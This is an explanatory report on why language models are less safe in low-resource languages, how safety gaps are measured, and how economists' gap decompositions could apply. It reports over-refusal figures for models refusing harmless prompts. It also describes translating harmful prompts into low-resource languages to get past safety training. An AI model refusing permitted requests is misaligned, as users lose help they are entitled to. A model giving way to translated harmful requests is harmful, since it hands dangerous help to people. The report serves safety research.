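# Why AI models are less safe in some languages: separating the effects of data, capability and safety training

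## Training stages, language resources and safety tests

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large collections of text and then produce text of their own. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as for help building a weapon, but this training works better in some languages than in others. A model that refuses a request in English may answer the same request in Bengali or Swahili. A safety gap is the difference in safety between one language and a reference language, usually English. Researchers have proposed three main causes: the model was trained on little text in the language, it is less skilled in the language generally, or its safety training covered the language poorly.

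### How developers train a model

A model processes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common English word is usually a single token, while a rare word takes several. The tokenizer, the program that splits the text, tends to break rarer languages into more tokens. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) note in *BYOL*, a Microsoft project for adding languages to existing models, that this makes a model slower and more expensive to use in those languages.

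Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, much of it from the web. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts and often dozens of languages, but it has not been specifically trained to answer questions or to decline to answer them.

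Developers then turn the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it example requests with good answers and adjust it to make such answers more probable. They next use preference training, which relies on comparisons between answers. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the classic version in three steps. People rank different answers to the same request, developers train a separate "reward model" to predict those rankings, and they then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons.

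Safety training is usually part of these two stages, not a separate one. Some fine-tuning examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, and some comparisons rank a refusal above a harmful answer. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, released a copy of the model after every stage, which makes the effect visible. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested these copies on two sets of harmful prompts in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. On the first set, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, and the rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. It rose somewhat after DPO and was 3.9% after a last round of reinforcement learning (training by reward). On the second set, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and ended at 9.8%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came with supervised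 fine-tuning. A variant that went through reinforcement learning on general tasks without the fine-tuning stages gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of the first set, more than the base model, so later training does not produce refusals by itself.

A model's safety in other languages depends on which languages its safety examples are in. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's preference data contains roughly 260,000 pairs of answers, of which 26,706 concern safety and 6,500 fall in a separate multilingual category. Many of the safety pairs come from WildGuardMix, a collection of English prompts. Most of the refusals a model learns from this data are therefore in English, and any safety it shows in Swahili has to carry over from English.

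### High-resource and low-resource languages

Zamir and colleagues point out that people speak over 7,000 languages, but about 90% of the text in Common Crawl, the web archive behind much pretraining data, is in just twenty of them. *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) lists 10.7 gigabytes of text for English Wikipedia and 54.4 megabytes for Swahili Wikipedia, about 200 times less. Wikipedia in Twi, a major language of Ghana, has 8.6 megabytes. Researchers call languages with a lot of digital text high-resource and those with little low-resource.

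The most common way of sorting languages comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). They counted each language's Wikipedia pages, as a measure of plain text, and its entries in two large catalogues of labelled datasets (text that people have annotated for some task), and used these counts to sort languages into six classes.

| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
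|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Afrikaans, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Vietnamese, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

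Researchers often combine the six classes into broader groups. In *MLAIRE* (2026), a test of multilingual search, classes 0 to 2 count as low-resource, class 3 as mid-resource and classes 4 and 5 as high-resource.

The Joshi classes are now several years old, and Zamir and colleagues argue that web text has changed too much since 2020 for them to still be useful. They instead sort languages by the number of words in a cleaned web collection. Languages with up to 5 million words are "extreme-low", those with up to 2 billion are low, those with up to 100 billion are mid, and those with more are high. The order of the older classes has still held up fairly well. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the corpora, models, tests, grammars, dictionaries and translated text available for them. Nearly 74% of the languages scored below 10. When they compared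 two languages from different Joshi classes, the one in the higher class had the higher score 96.2% of the time. Scores vary widely within a class, though, and those in class 0 range from 0 to 60.

Readers comparing safety studies have to watch for these differences because "low-resource" has no fixed meaning. Massoud and Ahmadi found researchers applying the label, or a similar one, to 1,073 languages, some with a few hundred speakers and some with over a billion. Bengali, for example, belongs to Joshi's class 3, so it would be mid-resource in MLAIRE, but one of the best-known safety tests treats it as low-resource because it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl.

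### How researchers test for safety

A safety test is a list of harmful prompts, such as questions about how to rob a bank or hide self-harm. Researchers give the model each prompt and classify its answers. A refusal is an answer that declines to help. The attack success rate, which some researchers call the unsafe rate, is the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer, so 30 unsafe answers to 300 prompts is a rate of 10%. Others report the share of prompts that don't get an unsafe answer. In the *Olmo 3* (2025) technical report, for example, "refusal accuracy" is 100% minus the attack success rate on most of the tests.

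A low rate of unsafe answers is good only if the model still answers harmless questions. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) therefore also reports over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. In the paper's comparison, GPT-OSS-20B gave almost no unsafe answers but refused 32% to 45% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

To compare languages, researchers need the same prompts in each, and they usually get them by translation. Two such benchmarks from 2023 appear often in the research.

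Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, built MultiJail from 315 English prompts, 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from Anthropic's collection of attacks. Native speakers translated the prompts into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample. The researchers grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl: Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese have more than 1% each; Arabic, Korean and Thai have between 0.1% and 1%; and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese have less than 0.1%. They machine-translated each answer back into English and had GPT-4 label it safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or incoherent). Invalid answers stay in the total but do not count as unsafe, so a model that understands a language too poorly to answer sensibly can look safer in that language than it would if it understood.

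*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) presents XSafety, a larger test with 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts cover 14 kinds of safety problem, with 200 for each, and 13 of the 14 come from a Chinese safety test. The team removed prompts tied to China, ran the rest through Google Translate and had professional translators correct the output in two rounds, which changed 15.5% of it and then 3.4%. The translators could also adapt prompts where the harm made little sense in another culture. All ten languages are widely spoken, so XSafety provides little evidence about languages with few speakers.

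*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 papers and found that 89.7% of the safety datasets included at least one language from the top class in Joshi's ranking of languages by available data, while 7.7% included one from the bottom class. Many of the datasets relied on machine translation alone.

### What the 2023 tests found

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment, from 2023, in which translating harmful English prompts into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safety training 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages.

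The MultiJail rates were much lower but followed the same pattern. Deng and colleagues measured an unsafe rate for GPT-4 of 0.95% in English, an average of 3.60% in high-resource languages and 10.16% in low-resource ones. For ChatGPT, which then ran on the older GPT-3.5, the figures were 0.63%, 4.34% and 14.92%. The counting method may explain part of the gap between these rates and the 79%. When Deng and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of the three low-resource languages, GPT-4's rate rose from 10.16% to 22.86%.

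Each of these averages covers three languages. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 28.25% of the Bengali prompts, but the reported averages imply that Swahili and Javanese averaged only about 8%, which is less than the 11.32% for the medium-resource group. So, at least for ChatGPT, the steady rise from group to group depends heavily on Bengali, which has hundreds of millions of speakers.

Wang and colleagues tested four models on XSafety and found all of them less safe outside English. In English, 1.0% of ChatGPT's responses were unsafe, compared with an average of 15.9% in the other languages. For PaLM-2, a Google model, the figures were 10.3% and 18.7%. Bengali was again the worst language for ChatGPT, at 37.4%.

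These models are all old now, and later results are more mixed. In 2026, Neuwinger and colleagues tested recent open models with prompts translated into 60 languages. Olmo 3.1 behaved much as the 2023 models had. None of the original English prompts worked on it, but translated versions succeeded 13.7% of the time. For Qwen3.5-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the success rate was at or below 0.5% in both English and translation. At least one model, Llama 3.3, was less safe in English than in translation. Researchers therefore need to test for a safety gap in each model and language, because they can't infer one from the amount of text a language has.

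### Three causes and three remedies

Safety training is an obvious possible cause of safety gaps between languages. Deng and colleagues suggested in 2023 that models learn many languages in pretraining, but that later safety training does not cover them as well. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of how unevenly safety research covers languages. It collected nearly 300 papers from the main language-technology conferences and workshops of 2020 to 2024 and excluded the 28% that did not concern safety. Papers on English alone outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, when there were 118 English-only papers and 35 others. Chinese, the second most studied language, received about a tenth as much attention as English. Half of the English-only papers did not state which language they studied.

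Yong and colleagues also found that, of 24 top-ranked models with a published system report, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only 5 of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Some developers may do this work without reporting it. Outsiders often cannot tell how much safety training a model had in a given language, so it is hard to say how much of a safety gap between languages is due to that training.

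Factors other than safety training may also make models less safe in some languages. After reviewing 50 studies, Lemofouet and colleagues list uneven pretraining data alongside a lack of preference data in native languages and poor transfer of safety behaviour between languages. Weaker general capability may contribute too, since models tend to perform worse in languages that are rare in their training data, and a model that misreads a request may not detect that it is harmful.

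The three causes are linked. A model trained on little text in a language understands that language less well, so safety training in English carries over to it less. Languages with little text also tend to have few safety examples. The finding that a model is less safe in low-resource languages therefore, on its own, fits all three explanations about equally well.

The difference matters in practice to developers. For example, a model might give unsafe answers to 2% of harmful prompts in English and 20% in a language with 50 million words of usable web text, near the bottom of Zamir and colleagues' "low" tier. The developer might have enough money for only one serious attempt to close this 18-point gap.

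One option is to collect text in a language and continue pretraining a model on it. Zamir and colleagues did this for Chichewa, spoken in Malawi, and for Māori. They cleaned and rewrote web text, added machine translations of English text, and then fine-tuned the models on instructions in each language. Their models beat strong multilingual ones by about 12% on average across 12 benchmarks. This work is slow, and higher benchmark scores do not guarantee that a model will refuse harmful requests more reliably.

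Alternatively, the developer could improve general skill more directly, for instance by starting from a stronger model or fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers in the language. This makes sense if the model often misreads what people write. It could also backfire, because a model that writes the language better can write a more useful answer to a harmful request.

Adding safety examples probably takes the fewest resources of the options, and Neuwinger and colleagues show that it can work quickly. Fine-tuning a small Olmo 3 model on a mix of multilingual refusals, harmless answers and general instructions cut its attack success rate across languages from 21.5% to 4.3%. Safety improved almost as much in languages missing from the training examples as in those included. But the share of harmless prompts that the model refused rose from 2.7% to 28.4%, and its score on a mathematics test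 fell from 83.0 to 75.6. A later round of DPO reduced over-refusal only to 19.8%.

The best option depends on how much of the 18-point gap each cause explains. If most of it comes from safety training, training the model on a modest set of refusals in the language could close much of the gap, while years of collecting text might barely reduce it. If the model misunderstands half of what its users write, the same refusals could mostly teach it to turn users away.

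## What a safety gap between languages is and how it is measured

The 18-point gap in the example above is one rate minus another. If U(L) is the unsafe rate in language L, then:

gap(L) = U(L) − U(English)

A positive gap means the model is less safe in L than in English. To measure the gap, researchers have to decide which answers to count, how to compare the two rates, which language to use as the reference, who judges the answers and how to translate the prompts. These choices can change the size of the gap a lot, and some can change its sign.

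In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out when it makes sense to compare attack success rates. They treat an observed rate as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds against the model. They argue that comparing two rates makes sense only if the two probabilities are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each observed rate accurately measures its probability, which they call measurement validity.

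One example of incoherence from Chouldechova and colleagues is a published comparison in which a new attack on a Llama 2 model succeeded on 89% of prompts and an older attack on 31%. The new attack was tried 392 times on each prompt and the older one only once. A prompt that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time, so the comparison is weak evidence of which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also put plain harmful prompts to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once.

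They discuss models and attack methods, but their conditions apply equally to languages. For example, GPT-4's 22.86% on MultiJail came from three attempts at each prompt, so it is not comparable with the 0.95% from one attempt in English.

It is also unclear which prompts to use when comparing languages. Translated prompts keep the request the same, which helps when looking for the causes of a gap. But Yoruba speakers may ask for different things than English speakers, and a test of translated prompts does not measure how safe the model is on what they actually ask.

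### Which answers to count

Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) show in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* how much the choice of answers matters. They wrote or adapted 400 harmful English prompts about Nigerian life and politics, translated them into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and gave them to six models. Two native speakers per language judged whether each answer was harmful and, separately, whether it showed the model had understood the prompt. The results come from a sample of about 120 answers per model and language.

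GPT-4o Mini gave unsafe answers to 18% of the English prompts and 41% of the Yoruba ones, a gap of +23 points. Aya 101, a model built to cover 101 languages, gave unsafe answers to 60% of the prompts in English and 25% in Yoruba. Its gap of −35 points makes it seem much safer in Yoruba.

However, Aya understood only 28% of the Yoruba prompts, and it refused none of them. Some of its answers were stock phrases unrelated to the request. Like the invalid answers in MultiJail, these answers lower the unsafe rate, but they aren't evidence that the model would refuse a harmful request it understood. If Cohere, Aya's developer, improved the model's Yoruba and changed nothing else, the unsafe rate would probably rise.

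Anyanwu and colleagues attribute three of the negative Yoruba gaps, those of Aya, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B, to poor comprehension. Their published figures allow a rough test of this explanation, if we assume that a model gives unsafe answers only to prompts it understands and does so at the same rate in both languages. Aya understood 68% of the English prompts and gave unsafe answers to 60% of all of them, or about 88% of those it understood. If it understood 28% of the Yoruba prompts, we would expect unsafe answers to 88% of those, or 25% of all Yoruba prompts, which matches the observed rate. The table repeats the calculation for all six models.

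| Model | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in Yoruba | Gap (points) | Understood in Yoruba | Expected unsafe rate in Yoruba | Gap beyond comprehension (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | −35 | 28% | 25% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | −23 | 8% | 3% | +8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | −12 | 8% | 1% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | −7 | 92% | 12% | −6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | +15 | 31% | 7% | +24 |
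| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | 41% | +23 | 72% | 26% | +15 |

The test supports the study's interpretation for Aya and, very weakly, for Qwen3, which understood only about ten of the sampled Yoruba prompts and gave about one unsafe answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, comprehension more than accounts for the gap, which changes from negative to positive after adjusting for comprehension.

Comprehension explains almost none of Gemini's gap, since Gemini understood 92% of the Yoruba prompts. Anyanwu and colleagues describe this gap as near zero. That is reasonable, because the difference between roughly 16 unsafe answers in English and 7 in Yoruba could be chance.

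The comprehension scores also have problems. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 11% of the Yoruba prompts but understood only 8%, so some of its unsafe answers were to prompts it had not understood. It sometimes repeated the prompt word for word, and the annotators may have marked a repeated insult as harmful. They scored GPT-4o Mini as understanding 50% of the English prompts and 72% of the Yoruba prompts, which is hard to believe. It refused 47% of the English prompts, and the annotators seem to have counted most of those refusals as failures to understand. Yet they scored Gemini as understanding 98% of the English prompts, even though it refused 69%. If GPT-4o Mini understood nearly all the English prompts, its safety gap after accounting for comprehension would be about 28 points instead of 15.

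*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) measured comprehension more directly. Ten models received harmful requests in seven languages, each with a link to a web page that would help with the request. A model could decline to open the page, or open it and then answer. In a separate test, the models were asked to summarise in English what each request was for. The four smallest models correctly summarised 99.2% of the requests in English, but between 10.0% and 48.4% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

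After opening the page, these small models gave harmful answers 64.3% of the time in English and 52.7% in the four other languages. The researchers then left out copyright requests and compared the same requests across languages. Where the models had understood the request, the harmful share was similar, at 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the other languages. Where they had not, it was 63.8% in English and 53.7% in the other languages. This supports the idea that poor comprehension makes models look safer. But the models still often gave harmful answers to requests they had not understood, probably because the page was in English and they could pass on its contents anyway. The table's assumption that only understood prompts get unsafe answers is therefore too strong for models that can look things up.

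In the same experiment, the direction of the safety gap for Swahili and Haitian Creole depends on which requests are counted. The small models opened the page for 61.7% of harmful requests in English and 92.1% in the four lower-resource languages. Counting only requests where they opened the page, they were less harmful in Swahili and Haitian Creole than in English, but they were more harmful across all requests because they declined so few at the start.

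Leaving out refusals has a similar effect. When GPT-4o Mini did not refuse, 34% of its answers were harmful in English and 41% in Yoruba, a gap of 7 points. With refusals included, the gap is 23 points, mostly because the model refused 47% of prompts in English and only 1% in Yoruba. A researcher who studies only non-refused answers therefore misses most of the effect of safety training.

The unsafe rate over all prompts is the right measure of how much harmful help people can get from a model today. The rate over prompts the model understood better shows whether its safety training works in a language. *TukaBench* (2026), a test in African languages, recommends reporting unsafe answers together with "deflected" ones, which are off-target or incoherent, because either rate alone can mislead. Together, the two rates showed a clear pattern of more failures in languages with fewer resources.

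### Points, ratios and log-odds

Researchers can compare two rates by subtracting them, dividing them, or using odds. The odds of an unsafe answer are the share of answers that are unsafe divided by the share that are not, so a rate of 20% has odds of 0.25. The log-odds gap is the logarithm of one language's odds divided by the other's, and many statistical models use the log-odds scale.

For any two languages, all three scales agree on which is less safe. They can disagree about whether a gap is growing. Suppose the developer in the earlier example releases a new version that is safer in both languages:

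| Version | English | Other language | Difference | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2% | 20% | 18 points | 10 | 2.51 |
| New | 1% | 12% | 11 points | 12 | 2.60 |

The gap has shrunk in percentage points but widened on the other two scales. Users of the second language get fewer unsafe answers than before, but their relative disadvantage compared with English users has grown.

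Another drawback of ratios is that they depend on whether the researcher counts unsafe or safe answers. In the old version, the unsafe rate is ten times higher in the second language, but the safe rate is only about 18% lower. The log-odds gap is the same size either way. Neither ratios nor log-odds gaps can be calculated when the English rate is zero, as it was for Olmo 3.1, but the model's gap of 13.7 points is still meaningful.

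A gap in percentage points is the easiest to interpret and the most relevant to users. Its main weakness is that it can only be small for a model that gives almost no unsafe answers in any language, however unevenly the model's safety training works.

### The reference language

Comparing against a language other than English would shift all of a model's gaps by the same amount. The languages would stay in the same order, but a gap could disappear or change sign. In the figures from Anyanwu and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B is 15 points less safe in Yoruba than in English, but equally safe in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin.

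English isn't always the safest language, though it is a natural baseline. The best evidence of this from governments is a joint test by AI safety institutes and similar offices from eight countries and the European Union, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Human annotators decided which answers were acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

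On average, 85.1% of answers were acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other. Results in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. For privacy, though, English did worse than other languages, scoring about 8 points below the best language for one model and about 14 for the other. In English, the models often warned about privacy and then provided the information anyway.

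The institutes ran each test only once in most languages and had few annotators, so the exact figures are uncertain. An error in the English rate is especially harmful because it affects every gap. If a model does unusually well on the English prompts by chance, all the other languages will look worse by comparison.

### Errors by the judge

Researchers rarely have the time to read every answer, so they often use another language model as a judge. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what this does to the measured rate:

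measured rate = (T × true rate) + (F × (1 − true rate))

Here T is the share of unsafe answers that the judge correctly flags, and F is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models each have a true unsafe rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has a T of 76% and an F of 16% for the first model, and a T of 90% and an F of 30% for the second. If the same numbers came from one model in two languages, the judge's errors would produce a measured safety gap of 14 points when the true gap is zero.

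A judge that has the same error rates in both languages causes a milder problem. The measured gap is then the true gap multiplied by T − F. With a T of 76% and an F of 16%, a true gap of 18 points would appear as about 11 points.

Judges seem to make different errors in different languages. In the joint government test, the model judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on at most 5% in English. Most often, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help, an error that makes a model look safer than it is. Some of the disagreement was about whether an answer was a refusal, which matters less here than whether it was acceptable. The French team found that the judge and the humans agreed on acceptability 97% of the time.

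Researchers can isolate the judge by keeping the answers fixed. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) translated the same English answers into five languages and asked six models to judge every version. On prompts about violence and other obvious harms, Llama 3.3 70B's safety verdicts matched across languages 97.4% of the time, but GPT-4o Mini's matched only 84.6%. Since the answers were the same, the differences in verdicts must come from the judge or the machine translation.

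Choosing a judge that is good at the language may not solve this. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that one model, Tiny-Aya, had the best score on a Korean knowledge test but was the worst judge of safety in Korean. Readers also often lack the figures needed to correct for judge errors. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), several studies give only a single reliability figure for all their languages combined.

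A fixed scoring rule can be even worse than a model judge. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues, 2025) measured general skill, but the lesson also applies to safety. The study gave ten open models the same questions in English and Bengali and scored the answers in two ways. Exact matching accepted an answer only if it began in the required form, while a model judge accepted any answer with the right meaning.

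The average gap was nearly the same under both methods, 0.180 with exact matching and 0.169 with the judge, on a scale from 0 to 1. For individual models, the two estimates often differed widely. Five of the ten models gave more than 10% of their answers in the wrong form in at least one language, and their two estimates differed by 0.09 to 0.24. Qwen2.5 72B had a gap of 0.295 with exact matching and 0.089 with the judge, because about a quarter of its Bengali answers and hardly any of its English ones were in the wrong form. With exact matching, DeepSeek-R1 70B appeared to be better in Bengali than in English (a gap of −0.179), but with the judge it appeared to be worse (+0.057). It tended to reason before answering, which broke the required form more often in English.

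The judge made mistakes too, especially on one English test where it rejected many correct short answers. The results still show that a scoring rule can reverse the measured gap between languages if it is more accurate in some than in others.

Safety tests that look for set refusal phrases can make the same error. In the joint government test, English refusals usually began with a phrase such as "I cannot", while Farsi refusals often began with an explanation. The model judge missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the start of the response.

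In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, in 38 languages. For each prompt, they wrote two answers, one that agreed with the user and one that did not, and calculated which one the model gave a higher probability per token. This method avoids having to judge free text and does not depend on how well the model writes. However, it only compares two prepared answers, and the model might never produce either. A model that has little ability in the language will still give one answer a higher probability, perhaps only because its wording is more common.

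### Translation errors

A poor translation can widen or narrow the measured gap. If it hides the harmful part of a request, the model may answer something it would have refused in English, or it may give a harmless answer to a question that is now harmless. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that some kinds of harm survive translation almost intact while others are distorted or disappear. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found much larger gaps on badly translated prompts than on well translated ones, although translation quality explained little of the overall variation in safety.

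Even a correct translation can change what a prompt tests. In the joint government test, the Canadian team judged its Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's poems are out of copyright. A prompt meant to test whether the models would help infringe copyright in the poems was therefore no longer a request for anything illegal.

A model may also answer in a language other than the one being tested. In the Cantonese test, one model answered half of the prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin, so its "Cantonese" score mostly reflected its English and Mandarin answers to Cantonese speakers.

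Some prompts are poor tests of safety in every language. In *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models*, Vajjala (2025) points out that MultiJail's supposedly harmful prompts include "Who are the people getting married?" A model can safely answer this in any language, so prompts like it tend to shrink the measured gap in percentage points.

Nawal and colleagues provide an estimate of how much translation errors can inflate a gap. Across ten models, harmful requests in Igbo led models to open the linked page 27.5 points more often than the English originals did. The gap fell to 23.3 points when the researchers kept only the requests whose translations passed their strictest checks of meaning and harmful intent. The checks were automated because the team could not find suitable native speakers, so some errors may remain. But bad translation seems to account for only a small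 part of this gap.

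## How economists split a gap between two groups

Economists have long tried to explain why one group earns more than another. Men, for example, might earn more than women because they have more work experience on average, or because employers pay them more for the same experience. The standard way to separate these two explanations is the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, named after Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who each published a version in 1973. Oaxaca (2009) points out in *The Econometrics of Wage Decompositions* that the method applies to much more than wages. The two groups can be men and women, two hospitals, or workers in one country at two dates.

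### Kitagawa's method for rates

In 1955, Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a simpler method for comparing rates, such as deaths per 1,000 people. A town with many old people can have a high death rate even if its residents are healthy for their age. Kitagawa's method separates the effect of the town's age mix from the effect of its death rates at each age.

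Consider two invented towns:

| Age group | Share of town A | Share of town B | Deaths per 1,000 in A | Deaths per 1,000 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 70% | 90% | 2 | 3 |
| 65 and over | 30% | 10% | 40 | 50 |

Town A has 13.4 deaths per 1,000 people overall and town B has 7.7, a gap of 5.7, even though A has the lower death rate in both age groups. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, write out Kitagawa's formula for the two parts of such a gap. In words, it is:

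composition part = sum over categories of (average of the two rates) × (share in A − share in B)

rate part = sum over categories of (average of the two shares) × (rate in A − rate in B)

In the example, the composition part is 45 × 0.20 − 2.5 × 0.20 = 8.5, and the rate part is −10 × 0.20 − 1 × 0.80 = −2.8. Town A's older population adds 8.5 deaths per 1,000 to the gap, and its lower death rates take away 2.8.

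This calculation needs only the shares and the rates, so researchers can do it without individual records. However, it requires sorting everyone into categories. Ten characteristics with five levels each would produce almost ten million categories, most of them empty.

### From two regressions to a decomposition

Oaxaca and Blinder avoided this problem by using regression. According to Oaxaca and Sierminska, neither of them knew of Kitagawa's work.

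A regression estimates how an outcome changes with one or more characteristics. Suppose the only characteristic is years of schooling, S, and the outcome is the logarithm of the hourly wage. Economists usually take logs because equal differences in logs correspond to equal percentage differences in wages. They fit a separate line for each group:

log wage in group A = a(A) + b(A) × S

log wage in group B = a(B) + b(B) × S

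Here a is the intercept, the predicted log wage with no schooling, and b is the slope, the amount each year of schooling adds. A line fitted by ordinary least squares, the most common method, always passes through the point where both schooling and log wage are at their averages. If M(A) and M(B) are average schooling in the two groups, the gap in average log wages is therefore:

gap = [a(A) + b(A) × M(A)] − [a(B) + b(B) × M(B)]

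The next step is to ask what group B would earn with its own schooling but on group A's line. This is a(A) + b(A) × M(B). Adding and subtracting this amount gives the twofold decomposition:

gap = b(A) × [M(A) − M(B)] + {a(A) − a(B) + [b(A) − b(B)] × M(B)}

The first term is the explained part, which is due to the difference in average schooling. Everything in the curly brackets is the unexplained part, which is due to the difference between the two groups' lines. Group A is the reference group because its slope sets the value of the extra schooling.

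In another invented example, group A averages 14 years of schooling and its log wage line is 1.0 + 0.10 × S. Group B averages 12 years and its line is 1.0 + 0.08 × S. The average log wages are 2.40 and 1.96. The gap is 0.44, so a typical wage in group A is about 55% higher. On A's line, someone with 12 years of schooling would have a log wage of 2.20. The explained part is therefore 2.40 − 2.20 = 0.20 and the unexplained part is 2.20 − 1.96 = 0.24.

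Group B can equally well be the reference. On B's line, 14 years of schooling corresponds to a log wage of 2.12, so the explained part is 0.16 and the unexplained part is 0.28.

The threefold decomposition shows where the difference between these answers comes from. It values the extra schooling at B's slope, values the difference between the lines at B's average schooling, and puts what remains in an interaction term:

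interaction = [b(A) − b(B)] × [M(A) − M(B)]

In the example, this is 0.02 × 2 = 0.04. It arises because group A has more schooling and also earns more from each year of it.

| Version | Explained | Unexplained | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A as reference | 0.20 | 0.24 | none |
| Group B as reference | 0.16 | 0.28 | none |
| Average of the two slopes | 0.18 | 0.26 | none |
| Threefold | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

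A twofold version counts the 0.04 as explained if A is the reference, as unexplained if B is the reference, and as half of each if the slopes are averaged. Kitagawa's two-part formula averages in the same way, and she also had a three-part version with an interaction. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's method and the Oaxaca-Blinder method give identical results when the outcome is yes or no, all the characteristics are categories, and the researcher fits a linear regression and uses the same reference rates for both.

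When the groups differ in several characteristics, the explained part of the gap is the sum of their separate contributions. *Decomposition Methods in Economics* (Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, 2010), a standard survey of the field, illustrates this with the wages of American men and women in 2000. The gap in average log wages was 0.233. With men as the reference group, differences in characteristics explained 0.197 of that 0.233, including 0.137 from lifetime work experience. The remaining 0.036 was small enough to be due to chance.

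### Why the unexplained part does not measure discrimination

The unexplained part of the gap, here 0.036, can be larger or smaller than the effect of discrimination for several reasons. Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, interpreted the part due to different coefficients as the effect of discrimination, and some economists still call it discrimination.

The regression may leave out something that affects wages. In the invented example, suppose workers in group A have five more years of experience than workers in group B with the same schooling, and each year adds 0.02 to the log wage in both groups. Experience would then account for 0.10 of the 0.24 that schooling does not explain.

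Some omitted variables don't cause this problem. If more able people get more schooling, a regression that omits ability will overstate how much schooling raises wages. But Fortin and colleagues show that the split into explained and unexplained parts can still be right, as long as ability is distributed the same way in both groups among people with the same measured characteristics. They call this assumption ignorability. It might fail for men and women because they differ in how they decide whether to take a job. For instance, if women with low potential wages stay out of work more often than similar men, the women in the data will be unusually able for their schooling, and the unexplained part will understate how differently employers treat the two groups.

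Unequal treatment can also affect the characteristics being compared. Suppose group B has two fewer years of schooling only because universities turned away many of its applicants. The decomposition would still count 0.20 of the wage gap as explained. This is arithmetically correct, since the missing schooling does lower B's wages, but the explained part of a gap can still be unfair. People who expect discrimination at work may also get less education. Holding schooling fixed removes these indirect effects from the estimate, so the remaining gap reflects, at best, only unequal pay for equal schooling.

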